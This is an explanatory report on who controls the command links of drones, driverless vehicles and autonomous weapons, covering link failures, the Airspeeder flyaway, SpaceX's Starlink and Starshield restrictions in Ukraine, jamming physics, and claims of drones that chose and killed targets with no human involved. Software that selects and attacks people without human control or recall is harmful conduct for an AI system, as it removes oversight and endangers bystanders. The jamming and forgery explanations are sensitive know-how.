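# Who controls the command link between people and autonomous weapons, vehicles and drones

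## What a command link is and how it can be cut

A command link is the whole path that carries a person's orders to a machine and the machine's reports back. It includes radio, software, servers and cables, and often a satellite. A remotely flown aircraft needs its link almost continuously, while a driverless car needs one now and then, when its software cannot resolve a situation. An autonomous weapon, which once activated can select and attack targets without further human intervention, may need no link to finish its task, but without one nobody can call off the attack.

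The person who gives the orders rarely owns the whole command link. Companies and states run parts of it, and attackers can sometimes reach it. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the machine will do if orders stop arriving.

### One order, out and back

Suppose a pilot in a control room tells a drone a hundred kilometres away to turn left. Software at the pilot's console turns the movement of a control into a time-stamped message. The operator, the company or military unit that flies the drone, controls the console. A supplier usually wrote the software and may still be able to update it or suspend the licence remotely. The message then travels over a network company's cables to a ground station or a mast, where a satellite firm or a mobile network sends it on by radio. A receiver on the drone picks it up, and the flight computer turns the aircraft. The state has power over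 most of these points, since it licenses radio spectrum and can order a network on its territory to cut service. No one owns the air between the mast and the drone, and anyone with a strong enough transmitter can interfere with the signal there.

The drone's report (position, speed, remaining battery, perhaps a picture) travels back along the same path. The *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, calls the link that carries commands the uplink and the link that carries the aircraft's status the downlink. Either can fail while the other still works. A pilot who orders a left turn will see the drone fly straight on if only the uplink has failed. If only the downlink has failed, the drone will turn, but the pilot won't know that it did.

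ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of standards from the United Nations civil aviation agency, describes this path for remotely piloted aircraft. The standards apply from 26 November 2026. One or more providers may run the link, and each state must name an authority to oversee them. The operator must have a service agreement on safety, performance, coverage and security, even if it is its own provider. The chapters on satellite systems and the passage on priority access still contain only the words "to be developed".

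Long chains are fragile because every part has to work. If a message passes through five parts in turn, and each works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others, all five work together about 95% of the time (0.99 to the fifth power). Adding a second chain of the same quality raises the chance that at least one works to about 99.8%. A document of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes links with many components in series or in parallel. The 99.8% figure assumes that the two chains fail independently, which they don't if the same company can switch off both or if both end at one antenna.

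The effect of losing the link to a road vehicle depends largely on what the link carries. In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes the vehicle in real time. In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself and the distant person gives advice or approval, for instance to cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry. At 100 km/h, a remotely driven car travels about 28 metres for every second that the driver's picture is frozen. A car with remote assistance can keep driving itself during the same interruption, but if its software will not proceed without approval, a failed link leaves it standing wherever it stopped for that approval.

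### Five ways to lose control

Someone can jam the link by transmitting stronger interference over the radio signal so that the receiver cannot read it. A neighbour's more powerful device can accidentally do the same to a baby monitor.

A company or state that runs part of the link can also withhold it by refusing service or shutting it down. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), SpaceX blocked its Starlink satellite service for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February.

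Congestion can block a command link without anyone intending it. In a full stadium, a phone can show a signal and still fail to send a message, even though the network is running. A queue can also form when more vehicles request assistance than there are people to answer. ICAO partly addresses congestion with a fixed order of priority, which puts flight-control messages first and routine telemetry well down the list.

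Attackers can also send forged commands, which are orders that a machine accepts although no authorised person sent them. For example, a television in a bar will change channel for any customer with a universal remote, because it doesn't check whose remote it is. Authentication guards against forgery by checking that a message comes from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it on the way.

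Finally, the machine may ignore an order that arrives intact, or it may cut the link from its own end. A lift in fire mode ignores the call buttons on every landing, and a phone with a nearly flat battery may drop its data connection. These are benign versions of the failure, because a designer chose both behaviours for good reasons.

A forged order looks valid to the machine, whereas the other failures usually look like an absence of orders. A receiver can detect interference as unusual noise, but the noise does not establish who caused it or whether the provider has also suspended the account. Hills and weather add to the uncertainty, because in the ITU document natural variation in the signal leads to the same lost-link state as interference. When a machine does not respond, the operator also cannot easily tell whether the order never arrived or the machine received it and did not act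 on it.

In late November 2025, a lost satellite link began accidentally disabling Porsches across Russia. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reported sudden engine shutdowns in Moscow, Krasnodar and elsewhere after cars lost the connection to their alarm modules. Thubron's *Hundreds of Porsches across Russia stopped working after unexplained satellite outage* attributes the shutdowns to an anti-theft system that treated a lost connection as a theft in progress, locked the engine and cut the fuel. This rule makes some sense for a single car, since a competent thief would try to disable the tracker, but much less when cars across a country lose their connection.

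The cause remained in dispute. A spokesperson for Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said somebody might have done it deliberately, but offered no evidence. By January 2026 mechanics were blaming jammers meant for drones, which they said gave the cars a distorted or alien signal. iDNES.cz's *Náhle přestanou jezdit. Porsche a BMW v Rusku mají problém* reported this explanation, which is the mechanics' opinion and not the finding of an inquiry. A jammer, a provider's refusal or an ordinary fault could each have disabled a car in the same way. Owners paid whatever the cause, and one driver in the Czech report spent 28,000 roubles on reprogramming, with no guarantee that it would last, and another 32,000 on towing.

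### What to do with silence

A link is lost when a machine has received no valid signal from its operator for longer than a set time. Designers set this limit so that the machine doesn't react to every dropout. Under ICAO's standards, a shorter gap counts as an interruption, and the aircraft enters the lost-link state only when the gap outlasts a limit suited to the airspace. With a short limit, every passing fade becomes an emergency, while a long limit leaves the aircraft without a pilot for longer before it responds. When the signal returns, the remote pilot has to act before the aircraft resumes normal control, presumably so that a patchy link doesn't repeatedly switch control on and off.

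Once the timer runs out, the machine can stop, wait for the link to return, go back to its starting point, continue, or destroy itself. A rule that it halts or stands down is called "stop on silence", and a rule that it carries on with its task is called "continue on silence".

A car that loses its link on a motorway can cause a fatal crash if it stops in a live lane, where it becomes an obstacle to the traffic behind it, although stopping is the obvious choice for most ground machines. Waiting there for the link to return prolongs the danger, and the car cannot go back. Continuing is reasonable if the car can drive itself, but reckless if a remote driver was steering. The least bad option is usually to leave the carriageway and then stop, but the car needs somewhere to go and enough driving ability of its own to get there.

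A drone that loses its command link over a crowd has no safe place to stop. If it cuts its motors, it falls on people. If it hovers, it can stay up only until the battery runs down. A programmed return works well over open country, but the straight line home may cross the rest of the crowd. The Alauda Airspeeder, a 95 kg electric racing drone, was designed to keep flying. Its makers flew it before about 200 guests at Goodwood in southern England on 4 July 2019. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, reconstructs the flight. About 65 seconds after takeoff, the pilot lost control. The onboard system, as designed, levelled the aircraft and held the last throttle command, which happened to be high enough to make it climb. The drone rose for more than four minutes to around 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners hold for Gatwick, until the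 battery ran out. It came down in a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses and, by luck, injured nobody.

A missile that loses its link in flight cannot park, and most designs cannot wait for the link to return. If it turned back, it would head toward its own side. If it continues, it may hit a target that the commander has just learned is a school. Self-destruction spares the target, but the wreckage could still hit people, and an enemy who learns of the rule can bring down every such missile by jamming. Civil aviation also uses deliberate destruction. The American definition of a lost-link procedure, copied in 123ATC's *Lost Link Procedure*, requires the operator to terminate the flight if the link cannot be re-established, which is reasonable over open sea.

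Someone has to choose among these responses before the link is lost, often without knowing where the machine will be when that happens. According to the American air traffic instructions reproduced in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, operators programme the response together with the flight plan. A controller who sees that a drone has lost its link must check the aircraft's certificate or waiver to find out what it will do next.

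### Permission and veto

The choice of response depends on a more basic design choice. A designer can require the machine to keep receiving permission to run, so that it stops when the permission stops, or can let it run unless a veto gets through.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 allows machines like the walk-behind mower to move only while the person keeps acting on the control, which is a form of permission. Remote-controlled machines must stop both when they receive a stop signal (a veto) and when no validation signal arrives within a specified time (a permission). Compliance becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a supplier's handbook.

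The Airspeeder's "kill switch" needed a signal to cut the power, and without that signal the power stayed on. When the pilot lost control, his colleague sent the command and nothing happened. The switch's link was one-way, so the crew could not have known it had failed until they tried to use it. They had tested the range of the flight controls across the site, but not the range of the kill switch.

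If the drone had needed a permission signal to keep flying, it would have fallen as soon as the signal stopped, which would not have been safe either. The AAIB noted that at its permitted height of 20 metres and its top recorded speed, the drone would have travelled another 50 metres after losing power, and that it had taken off 60 metres from the building where most of the guests stood. Still, a fall inside a closed aerodrome seems less risky than a fall from 8,000 feet onto whatever is below.

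The choice between permission and veto also affects who has power when the link fails. If a machine needs permission to act, anyone who can block the link can stop it, including a jammer, the satellite company, the network operator and the state that regulates them. Thubron mentions a European investigation prompted by the same worry, into whether the Chinese manufacturer of electric buses could shut them down remotely. If a machine acts unless vetoed, blocking the link prevents its recall. An army that expects jamming will therefore lean towards the veto for its weapons, so that the enemy can't disable them by blocking the link. People who live near the target have every reason to want the weapons to need permission. Forging commands has the reverse effect of blocking them, because a forger can keep a permission machine running and can halt a veto machine with one false stop command.

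A designer can use both permissions and vetoes in the same machine. A missile, for example, might need permission to launch but be subject only to a veto afterwards. The length of a permission also matters, because a machine with an hour-long permission may keep operating for up to an hour after someone jams the link.

ICAO's standards forbid a provider to cut a link intentionally without the remote pilot's explicit consent. This rule binds companies in civil aviation but does not prevent jamming. The standards also require link-management messages to be recorded electronically in the aircraft and at the controlling station, and the operator must keep these records for at least 30 days. The Airspeeder carried no flight recorder, and no rule required one, so the investigators had to work out its path from video. They made 15 recommendations, covering the operator's procedures, the airworthiness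 standards and oversight by the regulator, which had approved the flights without inspecting the aircraft.

Any failure of a command link therefore raises three questions: who could block or send the machine's orders, what the machine did when no valid signal arrived, and who was accountable for the result.

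## Starlink in Ukraine: a company that can withhold the link

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs Starlink, the satellite internet service on which Ukraine's army has relied since the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion. SpaceX engineers can withhold the service by changing its coverage from their offices in California. The company has cut off Russian forces at Ukraine's request and has limited the service for Ukraine. In the most recent case, Musk and the American government each say the decision belonged to the other.

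### From internet access to drone control

On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink stations. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active and more terminals were on the way. A Reuters investigation in July 2025 found that SpaceX had discussed the idea with the American government before the war. SpaceX also had little competition, since a cyberattack that Western officials attribute to Russia had disrupted another satellite operator. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals. Poland says it bought about half of them and pays to keep them connected.

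At first the terminals sat in trenches and command posts and on armoured vehicles, and carried information that soldiers used to find targets and direct fire. Washington Post reporters watched a three-man drone team near the Russian lines in Luhansk, for an article that Stars and Stripes carried in September 2023. The pilot followed a group chat about enemy positions over a Starlink connection, then sent drones to drop grenades on them. Surveillance drones also sent video through Starlink to commanders and scouts, who could see where a shell had landed and tell the howitzer crew how to correct its aim. If Starlink fails in this arrangement, a drone with its own local radio can keep flying, but its video doesn't reach the people directing the guns.

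Ukrainian engineers later fixed Starlink antennas to sea drones and bomber drones. Operators steered the drones and watched their video through the satellites, which made Starlink part of the command link. By 2026 many drone pilots were using Starshield, SpaceX's military-grade service, which runs on the same satellite constellation. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that pilots use Starshield to ram Russian attack drones with interceptors and to strike targets up to 125 miles behind the front, while ordinary Starlink mostly carries communications and data.

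### Refusal by area, terminal and speed

A satellite network has to know roughly where a terminal is to serve it, which gives the provider several ways to distinguish between customers. SpaceX divides its coverage into hexagonal cells and keeps the service inside a border by switching cells off. According to the trade blog DroneXL, a Ukrainian drone commander told The Atlantic that Ukrainian troops' terminals cut out at the border when they crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Zelensky said his defence ministry had since sought American approval and more than $1 billion to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

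SpaceX can also allow or block individual terminals, since each has its own identifiers. A list of approved terminals is a weak form of authentication because it identifies the device but not the person using it.

A speed limit can cut off terminals on fast-moving strike drones and leave those in trenches connected, without identifying any user. DroneXL reported that in early 2026 SpaceX disconnected terminals travelling faster than about 75 to 90 km/h, which hit Russia's fixed-wing drones and largely spared Ukraine's slower ones. The limit would presumably also have disconnected a passenger using a terminal on a fast train.

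With all of these methods, a drone that relies on the network in effect needs the provider's permission to operate, even if its designers never planned for that.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Musk and his biographer, Walter Isaacson, both say that Starlink coverage did not reach Crimea when Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk said he had refused an emergency request to activate it as far as the port of Sevastopol. Isaacson had first given a different account, in an excerpt from the biography published in September 2023. It said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. After Musk disputed this, Isaacson corrected himself, saying the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought the coverage reached Crimea. The Washington Post and CNN also corrected their stories,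 and the fact-checking site Snopes set out the sequence of events.

In Isaacson's corrected account, Musk declined to extend Starlink service rather than cutting it off. The distinction matters less for the sea drones, which could not carry out the attack without a connection.

Musk gave two reasons for refusing. He told Isaacson that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". After the book excerpt appeared, he added that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to provide it. Snopes asked the Treasury to confirm the point about sanctions but had received no reply when it published. The claim is plausible, because the United States has broadly prohibited supplying services to Crimea without a licence since December 2014, but it does not explain why Musk first spoke of escalation.

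Near Kherson, by contrast, Ukrainian troops apparently lost a service that had been working. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that in late September 2022 Musk instructed a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk province. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones stopped sending pictures, and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result, although Ukraine later retook the town.

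SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error, and Musk had written in March 2025 that "we would never do such a thing". The outage seems well supported, since two named people who were in the region also described it, though one remembered it lasting several hours and the other several days. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from three people whom Reuters did not name. They believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a nuclear response, a fear some senior American officials shared. The claim that the outage caused the encirclement of Beryslav to fail is harder to assess, because an encirclement can fail for many reasons and both people who blamed the outage were on the side that failed.

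Soldiers who lost the connection could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision to cut it off. Ukrainian officials telephoned the Pentagon and learned little. An ordinary failure could cause the same confusion. In July 2025 a software problem took Starlink down around the world, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it was down along the entire front for about two and a half hours.

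### The list of approved terminals

Russian forces were also using Starlink, although American sanctions forbid Russia from buying or using it. According to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026), they were using it for fixed battlefield communications by the end of 2023 and on drones at large scale from December 2025. A drone controlled by satellite is hard to jam, and its operator can steer it around defences in real time.

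In late January 2026 a Russian drone flew through Kyiv's government district, so low that officials on the seventh floor of the Cabinet of Ministers building watched it pass, then crashed into a nearby building without hurting anyone. Fedorov, by then defence minister, gave Musk evidence of Russia's Starlink use and asked him to block it. SpaceX wrote the software for an approved list in about a day, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site summarising the same Atlantic article as DroneXL.

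The cut-off came in steps, so accounts date it differently. SpaceX imposed the speed limit at the end of January. The Ukrainian rules took effect on 2 February, and Russian terminals dropped out in large numbers on 4 and 5 February. Ukraine compiles the list of registered terminals and SpaceX enforces it. Civilians register their terminals at post offices and administrative centres, while businesses and the armed forces have separate channels.

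Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, called the result a catastrophe for Russia and said all command of its troops had collapsed. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026) reports his claim alongside posts by Russian military bloggers. One admitted there was no alternative for the moment, while another insisted the radios still worked. Ukrainian soldiers who spoke to the Kyiv Independent for *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* were more cautious than Beskrestnov. A deputy battalion commander said the assaults had slowed but not stopped. The chief of staff of the Azov Corps had noticed no change, and a drone operator expected to gain only a few weeks.

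Almost all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the war. The Russian complaints are the most convincing evidence that the terminals failed, since the bloggers had little reason to invent a Ukrainian success. The effect on the fighting is much less certain. Babel credits the cut-off with enabling a Ukrainian offensive in the Oleksandrivka direction that retook more than 300 square kilometres. UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel* summarises an Institute for the Study of War assessment that credits Ukraine's medium-range drone strikes during 2026 with preparing counteroffensives in the same sector. Both may have contributed, and no published measurement separates their effects.

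The list also cut off Ukrainian units that had not yet registered terminals that volunteers and soldiers had bought privately. One officer said two of her combat positions lost contact until her unit brought in another system.

Russia looked for ways back onto the network. DroneXL reports that Ukrainian authorities arrested a couple in the Odesa region who had agreed to register a terminal for Russia in return for payment. Khimich later described a far larger breach, in which a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. SpaceX could enforce the list perfectly and still serve those terminals, because Ukraine had wrongly approved their registrations.

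### Starshield slows down

On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian units reported that Starshield terminals on drones were losing their connection in flight. Nobody had warned them, and Beskrestnov said several missions failed. One commander sent a video of two drones that climbed, lost contact and could not continue, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). By the next day the terminals were working again, but only up to 160 km/h. A source in the Ukrainian armed forces said standard Starlink terminals on drones had the same limit, so Starshield, the military service, had lost its advantage over them.

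If an interceptor exceeds the speed limit, its pilot loses contact, but below the limit it can't catch a jet-powered Russian drone. Cook reported that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their previous speed.

Accounts of who imposed the limit conflict. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites two American officials and a Western official who said the order came from inside the White House and that Defense Department leaders received a message to slow the service. At the time, the White House was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior American official responded that the president had made no such request, which left open whether someone else had. Musk said the American government owns and controls Starshield and therefore decides on any limits.

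Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied on 20 October that Washington had ordered anything and said the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Ukraine's terminals did not have access to the Starshield package at that point. h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026) reports both statements. Musk accused Kyiv of using the civilian system for lethal attacks in breach of its terms, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". PBS reported that Musk himself had ordered the slowdown, according to UA.News' *U.S. lawmakers have called on Trump to pressure Musk*.

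Ukraine may have been getting military-grade speeds on terminals that were officially ordinary commercial ones. That would reconcile some of these statements, and it would fit both Rubio's statement and Musk's talk of a loophole. This is a guess, and neither SpaceX nor the Pentagon has published the contract that could confirm it.

The limits eased in late October and returned in November. On 12 November Zelensky described them as systematic and said that some Russian strikes had got through because interceptors were too slow. SpaceX told Kyiv that there were no restrictions and blamed a technical issue. A senior member of the Ukrainian military told the Kyiv Independent that by 27 November the limit applied only over occupied territory (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). If that is right, a random fault is unlikely to be the cause, since faults don't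 usually follow a front line. A second military source blamed the limit for very high losses of medium-range strike drones and for cancelled missions. Ukraine's foreign minister said on 2 December that speed limits remained, according to UA.News' *Sybiga poinformował o ograniczeniu prędkości sieci Starlink na Ukrainie*.

### What the law and the contracts required

No published agreement obliged SpaceX to cover Kherson or Crimea in 2022. The company had supplied the first terminals, and donors had sent others. In its commercial terms at the time of the 2023 dispute, SpaceX wrote that Starlink was not designed or intended for use in weapons, and warned that modifying it for military use could bring it under American export controls. Those controls can require a company to get a licence before it helps a foreign army, but they do not oblige it to help. Sanctions are also prohibitions, and they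 gave SpaceX a legal reason to block Russian users once it could identify them.

The Pentagon became a paying customer in mid-2023. Neither side disclosed the terms, but Quilty Space, a research firm, valued the agreement at $537 million. Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026) describes a contract under which the government orders Starshield services through a Space Force office, and concludes that the executive branch alone controls whether the service is on. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the right to order a service doesn't by itself give a customer control of the network, and Hegseth's statement in October implies that SpaceX kept some discretion. The contract gave Washington leverage over SpaceX, but it gave Ukraine no publicly known right to compel the company to provide service.

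Congress could strengthen that leverage. A group of House members asked Hegseth to consider Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to prioritize its contracts, according to Fakti.bg's *New battle in Washington over Starlink*. They argued that a private provider should not have sole discretion over services that directly affect Ukraine's defence. The Act would help only if the administration wanted the service to run, so it offers no protection against a White House order to slow the service down.

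International law offers Ukraine little more. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Musk's earlier conversations with American officials would not meet that test if he decided alone in 2022, but a White House order to impose the limits in 2026, if there was one, almost certainly would. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also makes states internationally responsible for their companies' activities in space, which they must authorise and supervise.

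Even so, a state is liable only if it has broken an obligation, and one is hard to find here. No known treaty required the United States to keep a satellite service running for Ukraine. Two senior Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, DeLauro and McCollum (2026), wrote that restricting Starshield "could be seen as militarily assisting Russia". That charge is understandable politically, but in law, ending help to one side is not normally the same as helping the other. ICAO's rule against deliberately cutting a drone's link without the pilot's consent doesn't apply either, since it covers civil aviation.

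DeLauro and McCollum asked Hegseth to establish who had authorised the limits and under what authority. Members of Congress from Silicon Valley wrote in a letter that either a contractor had made life-and-death security decisions alone or the president had restricted an ally's military communications (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The Pentagon's inspector general declined nine members' request to investigate and said the Air Force was better placed to answer (UA.News, *Pentagon inspector rejects request over Starlink operations in Ukraine*). After the limits returned, Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Thom Tillis demanded that SpaceX and the Pentagon preserve their records and hand over the contracts (UA.News, *US senators call for investigation into Starshield restrictions for Ukraine*).

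### Should a provider be able to refuse?

There is a reasonable case for letting a company withhold the link. Firms are generally free not to sell weapons, and an internet provider should arguably keep that freedom when a customer attaches its product to a bomb. SpaceX also took on some of the risk. In September 2022 Russia warned the United Nations that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" could become a legitimate target for retaliation, and Starlink serves millions of civilians in other countries. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Starlink for offensive use and had taken steps to prevent it.

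But the timing of a refusal matters a great deal. According to Musk, Ukraine asked in the middle of the night for coverage near Crimea that it had never had. Reuters reported that troops advancing near Kherson lost a service they were already using, without notice. A company that objects to some uses could publish where its service works and which uses it allows, and warn customers before changing either, so that commanders could plan around the limits.

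The stronger objection is that one owner makes the decision. Musk had to weigh the risk of nuclear war against the success of another country's offensive, and nobody could review or appeal his decision. His company's position has also shifted. In early 2026, according to The Atlantic's source, SpaceX's leadership told the team working on the approved list to use Starlink for anything that would help Ukraine. In October, Musk accused Kyiv of breaking the rules by using Starlink for attacks. He also has interests a neutral decision-maker would not, including about $22 billion in American government contracts and a large Tesla factory in China. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, complained that his "whims" could decide who gets access to vital infrastructure.

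Moving the decision from Musk to Washington would make it easier to say who was responsible, provided Washington admitted to it, but would leave Ukraine no less dependent. It also wouldn't make sense for Ukraine to ask for a network that nobody can switch off, because in February it needed SpaceX to cut off the Russians. Ukraine would be better served by advance notice, a published reason and an appeal to someone other than whoever gave the order, with an exception for terminals the enemy is using.

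### The search for alternatives

Governments that don't trust these arrangements have started looking for other satellites. Ukraine has expressed interest in GOVSATCOM, an EU project that pools satellite capacity from member states and companies for government use. In December 2024 the EU also signed a contract for IRIS², its own constellation of about 290 satellites. Taiwan, which worries about Musk's business in China, is developing a low-orbit network. In Italy, a person familiar with President Sergio Mattarella's views told Reuters that the country needed assurances that nobody could shut the service down, and "more than Musk's word". Russia also has a new network of its own, Rassvet, which already carries military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian military intelligence (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).

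No Western alternative was close to Starlink's size when Reuters compared them in July 2025. SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, and OneWeb, the nearest competitor, had about 650. A senior Ukrainian official said that replacing Starlink would take time and money, whereas "we have a working system". A publicly owned link could also be withheld. If Ukraine relied on European satellites, European governments could deny access during a dispute with Kyiv.

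Poland pays for several systems at once. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued that a country at war needs duplicate systems so that one can take over when another fails. Adding Starshield to Starlink doesn't achieve this, because SpaceX can withhold both. Infantry who lose the link can use ordinary radios or send a messenger along the trench. A drone deep in occupied territory needs a second link on board or the ability to finish the attack without any link.

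## Jammed drones in Ukraine and weapons that finish the attack alone

An enemy can often cut a drone's command link with a jammer near the target, without help from the company that runs the link. In Ukraine, both armies have responded by changing radio channels, replacing the radio with a cable, and fitting software that finishes an attack after the pilot has lost contact. In a few reported cases, the software also chose the target.

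### Why a weak jammer can win

Radio power thins out as it travels. In free space, with nothing in the way, it spreads over the surface of an ever larger sphere. That surface grows with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away picks up a quarter of the power. This is the inverse-square rule. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer have equally good antennas, the drone receives their signals in this ratio:

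jamming ÷ commands = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 1 km from a jammer that transmits at the same power as the pilot. The jamming signal reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the pilot's commands. Even if the jammer had a tenth of the pilot's power, its signal would be ten times stronger.

This affects attack drones more than most machines because they fly away from their pilots and towards whatever the enemy wants to protect. If the jammer is beside the target, a drone that has flown another 500 metres is 10.5 km from its pilot and half a kilometre from the jammer. The jammer's hundredfold advantage has then grown to more than four-hundredfold, so the link tends to fail near the end of the approach, when the pilot most needs it. The video may still get through, because its receiver is beside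 the pilot and far from the jammer.

On a battlefield, unlike in free space, hills and buildings also weaken signals. Directional antennas change the strength of the jamming relative to the signal, which helps explain why a satellite link from overhead is harder to jam from the ground.

Published estimates of drone losses count every cause of failure, including jamming, broken parts, bad weather and pilots' mistakes. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a defence institute in London, put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month in *Meatgrinder* (May 2023). In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025), they estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front and the pilot's skill.

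### Control up to the moment of impact

When the enemy jams a drone's radio channel, the simplest response is to switch to another. The jammer's crew must then find the new channel or spread their power over many. If they cover ten channels equally, each gets a tenth of the power, and the hundredfold advantage in the example falls to tenfold, which may still be enough to block the signal. As long as the new channel works, the pilot chooses the target, steers the drone to it and can turn the drone away until the last moment.

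A fibre-optic drone replaces the radio link with a hair-thin glass cable that unwinds behind it and carries commands and video as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, calls this link un-jammable in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He is right about radio interference, but the cable can snag or snap, and the weight of the spool leaves less capacity for explosives or a bigger battery.

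With a cable, the pilot also decides everything up to impact. But the pilot has to work within a cable's length of the target, which is dangerous. The New York Times reporter Kramer (2026) notes in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that pilots have become prime targets themselves.

### Control up to lock-on

Terminal guidance steers a drone through only the last stretch of its flight, near the target, where designers assume the link will fail. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen and then marks it, which is known as locking on. Software then finds the marked object in each new camera picture and steers towards it, with or without a signal.

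Human involvement often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact, according to Carey. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a civilian walks up to the targeted vehicle in that time, the pilot can call off the attack only if the link still works.

Terminal guidance is attractive because it helps more drones hit their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%. At 15%, an army needs about seven drones on average for each hit, and at 75% it needs between one and two. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial with the same crews and jamming, so the true gain may be smaller. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone firms, makes a much larger claim,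 that AI can make its user 10,000 times more effective, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). He can't mean the hit rate, because a drone that already hits one time in ten can improve at most tenfold.

Dozens of Ukrainian units use a drone from Azhnyuk's firms that NPR calls autonomous, but that word doesn't specify who picks the target. Ukraine's defence ministry was more precise about its new interceptors in June 2026, saying that the operator selects the target and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself (Outlook India, 2026).

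### Control up to launch

When the machine selects the target, the last human decision usually comes before takeoff. People choose the area, the time and the kinds of object that the drone may attack. Software trained on thousands of images then looks for those objects in the camera feed and steers the drone towards one. Without a working link, nobody can check the target before the explosion.

Ukraine has designed an interceptor called Octopus to find and destroy Russian drones in flight without a person approving each interception, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. A mistake in this role will usually waste an interceptor, but a mistake in an attack on people or vehicles on the ground can kill a bystander. Public evidence that either army has let software decide to make such ground attacks is thin, consisting mainly of two accounts that appeared in the summer of 2026.

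### The claim about Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that drones had killed Russian soldiers without a person choosing the targets. According to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were tested two years earlier and were set to destroy anything in a given area.

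In Watson's *Ukraine*, a Swiss news report, Kokhanovskyy said a Ukrainian unit that he did not name sent ten drones three to five kilometres to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After ten minutes they switched to what he called Terminator mode and searched for targets without any link, not even video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, a remark Tom's Hardware also quotes. He said piloted reconnaissance drones later found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry. The unit ran the test once, he said, and nobody developed the capability further.

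This is weak evidence. Kokhanovskyy says he supplied the technology, but he was not there and no video exists. Ukraine's military did not respond to New Scientist's questions. Artillery or a piloted drone could also have left the few bodies and the wrecked lorry, since this is one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front. As a drone entrepreneur, Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to describe his products as deadly. But the story is awkward to advertise with, because Ukraine officially bars AI from the final stage of targeting.

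Better evidence may never appear, because a drone with little or no link may leave no operator logs or video, as Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Without those records, investigators would struggle to check whether an attack was lawful, and an army could more easily deny the attack.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, people decided where the drones went and when the search began, but made no decisions after that. He did not indicate that the software could tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or from a civilian. If it could not, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians would have been safe only outside the search area.

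### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

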